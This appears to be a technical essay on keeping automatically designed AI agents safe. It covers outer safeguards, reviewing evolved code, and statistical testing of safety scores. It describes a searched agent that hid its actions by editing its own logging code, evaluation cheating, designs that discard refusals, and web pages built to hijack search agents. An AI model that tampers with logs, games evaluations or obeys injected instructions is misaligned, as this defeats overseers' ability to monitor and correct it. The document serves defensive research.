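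*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the outputs of models under attack. Human reviewers read 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. On sets balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance and could be wrong even when they agreed. Accuracy should be higher in ordinary use, because the reviewers saw only flagged outputs, which exclude the obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly. But if AgentBreeder's judge makes similar mistakes, red mode could select designs whose answers only sound harmful.

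Judges can also miss real harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as a different writing style, raised a judge's miss rate on harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. A search for safe designs could come across such a style and keep it because it raises the score.

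## Safeguards the search cannot edit, and review of the code

MaMa's designs include safety steps, such as a second agent that must approve important actions. Because these steps are part of the design, a later edit can weaken or delete them. A team can instead put some safeguards in code that the search cannot change. Someone then has to review whatever stays in the design.

### Blocking an action from outside

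Suppose a company's support agent must never delete customer records. The company could give the agent a database account without permission to delete, which no edit to the agent's code can change. If the company instead wrote the rule into the agent's prompt or added a function that asks for confirmation, a search that can edit the design could remove either one.

Let $R(H,x)$ be the set of actions that a design $H$ attempts on task $x$, and let $B$ be the set of actions that a program outside the design blocks. The actions that actually happen are

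$$E(H,x) = R(H,x) \setminus B$$

where the backslash means "except those in". Nothing in $B$ happens under any design, so the team can test the block once. It would have to recheck a safeguard inside $H$ after every edit.

The guarantee covers only the actions in $B$, and if blocking them lowers an agent's score, the search can favor designs that get around the block. An agent that can't delete a record might overwrite every field with blanks, and the search would keep that design if it solved more tasks. The company could block that too, but a rule broad enough to stop every such workaround might also stop the agent from correcting an address.

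### The fixed parts of a nearly unrestricted search

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Qiankai Xu describes a search in which the same model solves a batch of tasks and then rewrites the design it has been running on. The design starts as a 49-line program, and the model can change any file in it. Xu warns that the model may remove safety restrictions written into the design or cheat during evaluation, so all the safeguards are in parts that the model can't modify.

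| Fixed part | What it does | What the search gives up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution interface | Carries every model call and command, and records the run | Direct access to the model and the task environment | A harmful command that looks routine |
| Edit check | Rejects edits outside the design, edits over a line limit, and versions that can't finish a trial run | Large rewrites | The removal of a safety check inside the design |
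| Sandbox | Isolates the running code | Practice on real systems | Behaviour that causes harm only after release |
| Network limits | Block most websites while the model edits the design | Looking up other people's designs | Harmful methods that the model already knows |
| Scan of run records | Flags possible cheating in evaluations for other agents to check | Any points gained by cheating | Harm that isn't cheating |

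The execution interface has only two functions, one that sends messages to the model and one that runs a shell command in the task environment. Because the interface records a design's actions, the design can't hide them by changing its own logging code, as agent 114 did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a shell command can still delete files, so the interface prevents harm only if a team adds rules about which commands it will run.

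The edit check limits how many lines an update can add, and the limit falls from 500 in the first update to 100 in the fifth. Xu introduced it after earlier searches filled the code with patterns that held only for individual tasks. In one of those searches, the program grew to 1,210 lines in five updates. Deleted lines don't count towards the limit, so it doesn't stop the model from removing a safety check. A team that used this limit for safety would need a separate rule for deletions, such as having a person read each one.

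The trial run uses a scripted stand-in for the model, so it shows that the new code works but not how the real model will behave inside it. Xu accepts any version that passes the edit check, without comparing its score with the previous version's, and calls this a weakness of the method.

These fixed parts don't seem to have limited the search much. The models built image viewing and direct access to the environment's tools on top of the two functions. With GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved designs scored about 5 points above the starting program on unseen tasks, roughly level with designs built by engineers. The models also used little of their freedom. All four added the same basic features, such as cutting long outputs and limiting how long a command can run, and none built the memory or subagents that the prompt suggested. However, Xu didn't test the fixed parts separately, so their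 effect on the search is unknown.

Xu also compares this search with 12 others. Seven of the 13 can edit all of a design's code, and six are restricted to preset components. Only one lists a review among its conditions for accepting a new version.

### Harms that an outer safeguard can't see

The starting program's prompt includes an instruction never to cheat, which the model can delete. Xu adds a similar rule to the end of every task description, and this one is harder to remove because it comes from outside the design. But the design receives the description as ordinary text and controls what is passed on to the model, so an edit that shortened long descriptions could cut off the rule.

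There is no sign that this happened, but some evolved designs lost instructions by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol's design deleted older messages when a conversation grew too long. It did so in 11 runs on simulated banking tasks, and each time the first deletion included the customer's requests. Only one of those runs succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna's design deleted the user's request in 89 of 100 runs on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps.

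A user's restrictions can disappear in the same way. If a customer wrote "don't send any money until I've checked the amount", that message might no longer be in the model's input when it made the transfer. The banking system would receive an ordinary, permitted transfer. An outer safeguard could stop it only if it kept its own copy of the customer's instructions and could detect that the transfer violated them.

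An outer safeguard that checks only actions also can't detect the loss of refusals that AFlow's search caused. The resulting workflow returned malware as text, and its only action was a call to the model. A team could screen requests and answers outside the design, where the search couldn't remove the screening. But the screening would probably rely on a language model, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the judges that score safety.

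The interface and the scan also protect only the runs that use them, so a company that installs the finished design elsewhere has to install those safeguards too. Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the design after release and reviewing the evolved code before anyone uses it.

### Whether readable code makes a design easy to audit

Hu and colleagues think readable code could make automatically designed agents safer, while El and colleagues think such systems are hard to audit before they run inside an automated loop. Neither paper tests its claim, for example by planting faults in designs and counting how many of them reviewers find.

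The two claims apply partly to different stages. A person can read a finished program at any time, but the loop normally runs each candidate as soon as the meta agent has written it. If reading one program took 20 minutes, reading all 25 ARC candidates before their first run would take more than eight hours, and every repair after a crash would have to be read too.

Xu's search would be much easier to review in time, because its first stage has only five updates. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol added 262, 91, 54, 32 and 20 lines in these updates. A person could read each change before the next batch of 60 tasks. The first stage usually takes 9 to 14 hours, so a few hours of reading wouldn't slow it much. A search that makes a few updates and tests each one on many tasks therefore suits a team that wants to review code before it runs.

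A reviewer can learn from the code which tools a design calls, what permissions it needs, how many times it can repeat a step, and whether it tests its work before submitting it. They can often see that a check is missing or that nothing calls it.

The code doesn't show how the base model will respond to a prompt. A reviewer can read an instruction to pick the most complete solution, like the one in AFlow's workflow, but can't tell how often the model will then help with a harmful request. Designs that let the model write and run programs or shell commands are even harder to judge, because those programs and commands don't exist until the agent is working.

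A rule can also be easy to read and still have effects a reviewer wouldn't expect. In one of Xu's training tasks, the agent asked the user a question, got no reply, and placed an order it couldn't undo. According to the messaging tool's description, sending a message ends the agent's turn. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore added a rule that ends the task once the agent has used a tool with this kind of description.

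A reviewer would probably have approved this rule, since it matches the tool's description and stops the agent from acting without an answer. But in some GAIA2 tasks, the situation changes after the agent's first message, and the agent has to continue. The earlier design solved 8 of 20 such tasks, and the new one solved none. A reviewer would have needed to know about those tasks as well as the code to predict this.

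### Designs assembled for each task

Harmony Harness, from Yu and colleagues, makes a plan for each task instead of producing one fixed program. A language model acts as planner, selecting from the components that the search has developed, such as a build test or a security audit, and setting which steps run, in what order, and under what conditions. On 28 BaxBench tasks, the planner produced seven differently shaped plans, and the most common one was used for 39% of them.

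A plan fixed in advance would be easier to review, but the agent would perform worse. Compared with a fixed sequence of steps, planning for each task raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 10.7 percentage points (three of the 28 tasks) and used 8% more tokens.

The planner can't modify the components, so a reviewer has to read each of them only once. The combinations are the harder part. With ten optional components there are

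$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible selections, even before considering their order. A reviewer might approve a security audit that the planner then leaves out. An edit could also make the planner choose the audit less often without deleting a line of it, for example by changing how the design describes it.

A more practical approach is to set rules for the plans and have a fixed program check each plan before it runs. One rule could reject any plan that has no security audit, and another could require a check after the last edit. In the most common BaxBench plan, a build test, an endpoint check and a security audit run in parallel, and a single step then edits the code using their results. As Yu and colleagues describe it, nothing checks the code after that edit, so a repair could introduce a flaw after the audit has finished.

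The program should also save every plan. Reviewers could then compare how often the audit appears in the plans before and after an update, which would reveal a change that comparing the code would miss.

### An order of review

A reviewer with limited time can work through a design in this order:

1. Compare it with the seed design, or with the closest seed if there are several. This separates code that people wrote from code that the search added.
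2. List every check that the search has removed or bypassed. A check can remain in the code but no longer matter, for instance if the design ignores its result. The base model's tendency to refuse counts as a check here, so the list should include any step that discards refusals or tries again after one.
3. Trace every action that reaches outside the design, such as a model call, a file change or a network request. For each one, find out what supplies its input and what limits it.
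4. Read the lineage, meaning the chain of earlier designs that led to this one.

Examining each version in the lineage can reveal losses that comparing the final version with the seed would miss. In one of Xu's searches, GPT-5.6 Sol's fourth update had the model review finished work in a fresh conversation. The fifth update replaced this review with a check in the original conversation. The seed had neither, so comparing only the first and last versions would show the added check but not the dropped review. In another of Xu's searches, the model argued in its notes that checking work in the same conversation tends to repeat the original reasoning.

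### Reviewing the best ARC agent

The winning ARC design in Hu and colleagues' appendix is about 65 lines long, so it is a good test of this method.

The first problem is that the printed code wouldn't run. Near the end, it calls the existing revision module with a setting the module doesn't accept, when it should create a new module. Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for the appendix, which probably caused the error. A reviewer should therefore get the file that the evaluator ran.

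Hu and colleagues also print a simple self-refinement agent, similar to one of the seeds, that stops revising when its critic marks the answer as definitely correct. The winning design has no such stop, so it revises every surviving draft three times, even one that already solves all the example puzzles. It also accepts any revision that solves at least one example, so a program that solves one can replace a program that solved three.

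The comparison also reveals a mistake in the new feedback step. The design creates efficiency, readability and simplicity experts, but it passes these titles to the framework as names instead of roles. If the framework works as its printed outline suggests, all three keep the default role of "helpful assistant" and receive the same instructions. The design stores feedback by role, so each new review overwrites the previous one and only the last reaches the revision step. With five surviving drafts, the design discards the output of 10 of its 41 model calls.

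The simple agent has no safety check that the search could have removed. However, the winning design bypasses refusals, because it discards any draft that doesn't solve an example, including refusals, which contain no program. This makes no difference for grid puzzles, but in general programming it would weaken refusals much as the retry rule described earlier does. If the base model refused a harmful request 90% of the time, at least one of five independent drafts would comply about 41% of the time. The final step could still refuse, but it would receive only drafts that had complied.

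The design has a short list of outside actions. It queries the default base model, tests programs on the example puzzles, and runs one final program to get the answer. It imports no packages and opens no files or network connections itself. It tests every draft on the examples but runs the final program without testing it first. A sensible repair would be to run this test and use the best draft if the final program does worse.

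Two of those actions run programs that GPT-3.5 writes while solving the puzzle, so the reviewer also has to check the functions that run the programs and the sandbox around those functions, both of which are outside the design.

A design's lineage is harder to trace than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the meta agent sees the whole archive and a design has no single parent. Hu and colleagues had to trace the design's ideas by inspection, and found that the experts came from iteration 11. The reviewer should check whether the mistake with the roles also began there, since other designs may have copied it.

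This review supports Hu and colleagues' claim in the case of a short design. The code was readable enough to reveal wasted calls, missing tests and a way that refusals could be lost. But its labels were unreliable, because the three "experts" had no expert instructions and the "structured feedback" was the scrambled word list described earlier. The first-stage designs from Xu's search ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines, and a reviewer who relied on the names and comments in programs that long could easily miss such mistakes.

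## Testing a discovered design for safety

Reviewing a design's code can't show how the base model will behave, so testers have to run the design and the model together. A safety result applies to that combination and may not hold if either part changes.

### The same questions under four designs

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a design changes safety scores. Six models answered largely the same questions directly and through three simple hand-written designs:

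- In ReAct, one agent thinks, calls a tool if it wants to, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. Its tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question itself.
- In the critic design, a second copy of the model checks the first answer for unsafe, biased or false content. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately, and combines the results.

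The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a third tests for sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever view the user expresses. The fourth mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, and gives credit for refusing only the harmful ones. The table, based on 60,112 scored answers, shows the share of safe answers when the models answered directly and how many percentage points each design added or removed.

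| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

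(Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy questions, which had the lowest scores of the four sets, so its row isn't comparable with the others.)

On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference, while map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but its effects on individual models were much larger. Opus 4.6 went from resisting the user's view 49.0% of the time to 32.2%, and Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%. A team that tested map-reduce only on Llama 4 would have wrongly expected it to make Opus 4.6 less sycophantic.

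Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. On a control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the average by 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Some of them might also have switched on a rerun with nothing changed.

Gringras calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of design only 0.5%. The 0.5% measures the average effect of each design, in which gains on some models and benchmarks cancel out losses on others, so it isn't a reason to skip testing the design. Gringras also estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is far too wide to justify approving a release on one combined score.

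### How much came from the question format

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce tends to drop the answer options. When the model splits a question, each sub-question goes to a separate call that doesn't include the original question. Gringras traced 150 questions through map-reduce on three models. The answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than 5 of the inputs to any of the calls that answered the sub-questions. The last step receives the full question again, but it combines answers to sub-questions that usually had no options.

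Format matters even when the design stays the same. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format can change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often on multiple-choice questions, and Opus 4.6 did on open-ended ones. However, a simple program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring method.

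The gaps also can't simply be subtracted from the map-reduce result, because the open-ended versions of the safety questions scored higher, but map-reduce, which hides the options for part of the process, lowered scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ. To test the effect of the missing options more directly, Gringras added them back to every sub-question and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models.

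| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Map-reduce lost 173 safe answers across the five models, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. Opus 4.6 regained nearly all of its lost safe answers, while Llama 4 regained none. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

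Most of the loss on these questions therefore seems to come from a design that dropped information the model needed, and much less from a model that became more willing to do harm, though the user gets a worse answer either way. Automatic searches also produce this kind of fault. The ARC design scrambled its reviewers' feedback, and the evolved designs deleted the customer's request.

A design's name doesn't reliably show whether it has the fault. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has a version of map-reduce that passes the original question to every call. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, LangChain's version lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version.

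### Prompts and scoring rules

A search can also change safety by editing a prompt without changing the control flow. Gringras compared review chains that all made four model calls and differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias or misconceptions. The mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in all six models. The strictest bias review lowered it in every one, by 2.3 to 22.0 points.

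Strict review made the models too cautious on BBQ. When the accompanying passage clearly answered the question, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. On TruthfulQA, the strictest review for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six models, by up to 18.7 points. So an instruction that sounds like a safety improvement can help on one test and hurt on another, and checking only the number and order of the calls would not reveal the difference.

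The overall score on the benchmark of harmful and harmless requests can also mislead. The benchmark contains 375 harmless requests and 125 harmful ones, so a design that never refused would score 75%. The models averaged 74.5% when they answered directly. Map-reduce raised that by 8.4 points, partly because models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of them, down from 57.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. A team that looked only at the overall score might think map-reduce had made its agent safer.

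The scoring program can also change the results. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by looking for certain words. Gringras compared this method with a language-model judge on five exploratory findings and found that word-matching had created, reversed or overstated four of them. One result for DeepSeek changed from a drop of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6 under the language-model judge.

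The study is limited as evidence about discovered designs because its three designs are short, hand-written and use almost no tools, and its benchmarks measure what a model writes rather than what an agent does to files or accounts. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6. Designs found by search are usually longer and stranger, so expecting smaller effects from them would be optimistic.

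### Search agents and unreliable web pages

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, tested agents that search the web before answering, a setting closer to real use. They had language models write 300 harmless user questions and an unreliable web page for each. Some pages contained misinformation or a hidden advertisement, and others contained instructions meant to take over the agent. The test added one such page to five genuine results from the agent's first search and checked whether the agent's answer contained the intended harm.

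The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave a harmful answer in 90.5% of runs when the design searched once using the user's exact words. The rate was 77.8% when the model could call the search tool up to three times, and 57.4% under a "deep research" design that splits the question into several searches and reviews the results.

Deep research looks like the safest of the three, but Dong and colleagues then controlled the number of searches. In the table, the agent either decided when to stop or had to use every search it was allowed.

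| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, agent decides when to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool calling, all searches required | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, agent decides when to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, all searches required | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

When the number of searches was fixed, plain tool calling was safer than deep research. Deep research had done better mainly because it used more of the searches available to it, and each extra search gave the agent another chance to find pages that contradicted the bad page. An automatic design search that rewards designs for using fewer resources would tend to favour agents that stop early, which could make them easier to mislead.

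Users might not notice the unreliable page's effect on the agents' answers. With tool calling, a language-model judge rated the answers as slightly more helpful on average when the page was present (92.2 out of 100) than when it wasn't (91.4). The rating measured how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was true, so a search that relied on this kind of rating would not select for the safer design.

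The base model mattered at least as much as the design. With tool calling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmful answer in 4.6% of runs, compared with 77.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites helped very little. A separate filter roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages.

These rates are useful for comparing agents but are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on the real web. Dong and colleagues kept a test question only if a small agent gave the harmful answer when it saw the bad page but not when it saw only genuine results. This filter removes broken tests, but it also selects pages that are good at misleading agents.

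### Luck in the winning score

All these measurements become harder to trust when a search has picked the best of many designs. Suppose a search produces 200 designs that are all safe 80% of the time, and scores each one on 50 prompts. A single design has a 0.57% chance of getting at least 47 prompts right. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

$$1-(1-0.0057)^{200} \approx 68\%$$

Suppose a team runs 50 safety tests on each of 200 designs, and every design has a 20% chance of behaving unsafely on each test. The best score will most likely be 47 out of 50, or 94%. The team would believe it had cut unsafe behaviour from 20% to 6%, even though all the designs are equally safe and the best one scored higher by chance.

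Real designs do differ, so some of a winner's lead will usually be genuine. Say the designs' true safety rates are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 50 prompts, luck adds a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The genuine share of a design's lead over the average is then about

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+5.7^2} \approx 44\%$$

so a design that scored 94% would typically be about 86% safe.

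Testing the winner on new prompts removes this bias, provided the team tests only the winner. If it retests the ten best designs and releases whichever does best on the retest, the bias returns. If all ten are safe on 80% of prompts, the best score on 50 new prompts will typically be about 88%. A team that rejects a design after its final test and tries the next one is also selecting, so it needs new prompts for each test.

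The team doesn't need this correction if it picks a design on task performance alone and the search never used the safety prompts. The safety score then has the ordinary margin of error, which is about 11 points for 50 prompts, 5 for 250, and 2.5 for 1,000.

### What a clean test can rule out

A test in which nothing goes wrong still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it gets through 250 trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{250}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

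$$p = 1-0.05^{1/250} \approx 1.2\%$$

An agent that received 1,000 harmful requests a day could pass the test and still carry out about 12 of them. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to differ from one another. If a team runs 50 prompts five times each and the agent handles a given prompt the same way every time, the team effectively has 50 trials, not 250, and the limit rises to 5.8%. Repeats are still worth running, because they reveal agents that refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.

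A test with few prompts can detect a large drop in the refusal rate between two designs, but it will usually miss a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%, a team needs about 680 harmful prompts for each design. Detecting a drop as large as the one after AFlow's search, from 36.3% to 5.6%, takes about 25 per design.

### Whether security gains hold on new tasks

Yu and colleagues' secure-coding experiments show that safety gains can shrink or disappear on new tasks. On SecRepoBench's unfamiliar tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's code kept none of the 20-point gain mentioned earlier, while Harmony Harness kept 20.0 of its 36.6 points. The next table gives the number of secure solutions on the search set and both held-out sets. It also includes results from BaxBench, which had separate searches. Each column covers 58 tasks, 30 from SecRepoBench and 28 from BaxBench.

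| Design | Search set | New tasks, familiar kinds | New tasks, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 31 | 34 | 27 |
| Meta-Harness, scored on both objectives | 40 (+9) | 37 (+3) | 29 (+2) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, scored on both objectives | 40 (+9) | 34 (0) | 28 (+1) |
| Harmony Harness | 48 (+17) | 46 (+12) | 36 (+9) |

The two baseline searches had already lost most of their gains on new tasks of familiar types. Their designs probably fitted the particular tasks in the search set, or some scored well by luck when the search chose them. Either explanation is more likely than the change in task type, which Yu and colleagues blame for the losses. An ordinary held-out set would have revealed the problem without any unfamiliar types of task.

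Harmony Harness did much better, keeping about two-thirds of its gain on familiar kinds of task and about half on unfamiliar ones, but the held-out sets are small. Its 20-point gain on SecRepoBench is a net change of six tasks, from 14 to 20 secure solutions out of 30. How convincing that is depends on how many tasks changed in each direction, which Yu and colleagues don't report. If six became secure and none became insecure, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If eight became secure and two became insecure, the figure would be about 11%. Over all four held-out sets, the number of secure solutions rose from 61 to 82 out of 116, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

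Yu and colleagues also took designs found on one benchmark and ran them on the other. A Meta-Harness design from BaxBench produced secure code on only 43.3% of the SecRepoBench tasks, compared with 56.7% for the starting design. The Harmony Harness design from BaxBench scored 80.0%. On a new benchmark, Harmony Harness loads only its general components and leaves out those written for the old one, which Yu and colleagues think is why it transfers better.

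On CWEval, a third benchmark with 357 short coding tasks, the design from BaxBench produced secure code 89.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for a model that wrote its answer in a single attempt. The share of working code was 2 points lower. The comparison didn't include the seed design, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the search.

### A test protocol

A team with one discovered design could test it in this order:

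1. **Measure the seed design.** Run it with the same base model, prompts and settings as the discovered design. Without this baseline, the team can't tell whether a low refusal rate came from the search or was there from the start.
2. **Run harmful tasks and matched harmless ones.** Neither set should have played any part in the search. Report the two results separately, since a design can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The tasks should also arrive in the form that users will give them, so an agent that answers open-ended requests needs open-ended tests. A person should check a sample of the judge's decisions for both designs.
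3. **Test the agent with its tools.** In a sandbox, give it tasks that it could complete in a harmful way, and compare the files and accounts before and after. To test how it handles bad information, change one tool result and run the same task again with the genuine result, as Dong and colleagues did. If the agent will face people who adapt their attacks, some of the tests have to adapt too.
4. **Record what reaches each model call.** Check that safety instructions and the user's own restrictions are still in the input when the model chooses an action. Gringras recommends such a check for any system that splits work between calls. The presence of an instruction doesn't prove that the model will follow it, but its absence is a clear fault.
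5. **Repeat the search.** One design shows what a search can produce, not what it usually produces. If one search in five ends in an unsafe design, three searches will all miss the problem about half the time, and ten will miss it about 11% of the time. At the $500 that Hu and colleagues spent on their ARC search, ten searches would cost $5,000.
6. **Retest after a move.** A different base model or a new kind of task calls for the whole sequence again, including the seed design. The results for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 under map-reduce show that even the direction of an effect can change with the model.

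A team that can't do all of this should start with the seed comparison and a few dozen harmful and harmless tasks, which are enough to detect a loss as large as AFlow's. Repeated searches matter most to a team that plans to use the same search many times. A company that will release only one design should spend more of its money on testing that design.

### When the design keeps changing

Some systems update themselves after release or assemble a new workflow for each task, so a test of one version may not apply to the next.

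Yu and colleagues tested several generations of designs from one search on 30 held-out tasks. The best second-generation design wrote secure code on 19 of them, and the best third-generation design did so on 15. On familiar tasks, the number rose from 24 to 25. The four-task drop could be noise, but a team that had approved the second-generation design would have had no reason to assume that the third was just as safe.

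When an agent's design keeps changing through updates, the team has to test the procedure that produces the designs. It could run the whole update process in a sandbox, save a copy of the agent after each update, and put every copy through the same safety tests. The team might then report, for example, that none of 20 complete runs produced a version below the minimum safety score. Even this result would rule out only failure rates above about 14% per run, with 95% confidence. Counting every saved version as a separate trial would exaggerate the evidence, because each version inherits most of its code from the one before.

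The team can also require each new version to pass a safety test before it reaches users. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the process produces 20 unsafe versions over a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Updating less often or using a stricter test lowers that risk. Some of the test prompts should change each time, because the process could otherwise adapt to the test based on which versions pass.

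When a planner assembles a workflow for each task, as in Harmony Harness, the tests should cover enough tasks to include rare workflows. A workflow that the planner uses for 1% of tasks has an 8% chance of never appearing in 250 tests. If failures come from one combination of components, the team can add a rule against that combination to the plan checks described earlier.

### Rules for developers

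Formal rules on testing AI systems partly cover agent designs. According to Gringras, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of the large developers' safety frameworks to include tests for dangerous capabilities with scaffolds around the model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. These developers haven't done the same for the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness scores they publish with new models.

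Gringras also finds no requirement in the EU's AI Act, or in the guidance on automated benchmarks from the US standards institute NIST (AI 800-2), to test safety under different scaffolds or in more than one question format. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but does not specify which scaffold to use when measuring those qualities.

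A developer's test for dangerous capabilities measures how much harm the model could do inside a capable design, but a team with a discovered design wants to know how that design behaves with ordinary users, some of whom will make harmful requests. A model might pass the developer's test because it can't help anyone build a weapon, and then lose most of its refusals inside a workflow that a customer's search finds a month later.

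Gringras proposes that developers test every model meant for agents under at least one design that breaks tasks into pieces, report results in both question formats, and measure how many safety instructions reach the final model calls. Gringras also advises retesting the combination whenever the architecture or the review instructions change.

Following that advice literally in an automatic search would mean running a safety test after every edit, including edits to designs that nobody will ever use. A more practical rule would require a full test before a design reaches users, and another whenever the released version's prompts, tools, control flow or base model change. The rule should cover prompts because, in Gringras's experiments, stricter review instructions alone lowered one model's accuracy on the bias benchmark by 22 points.
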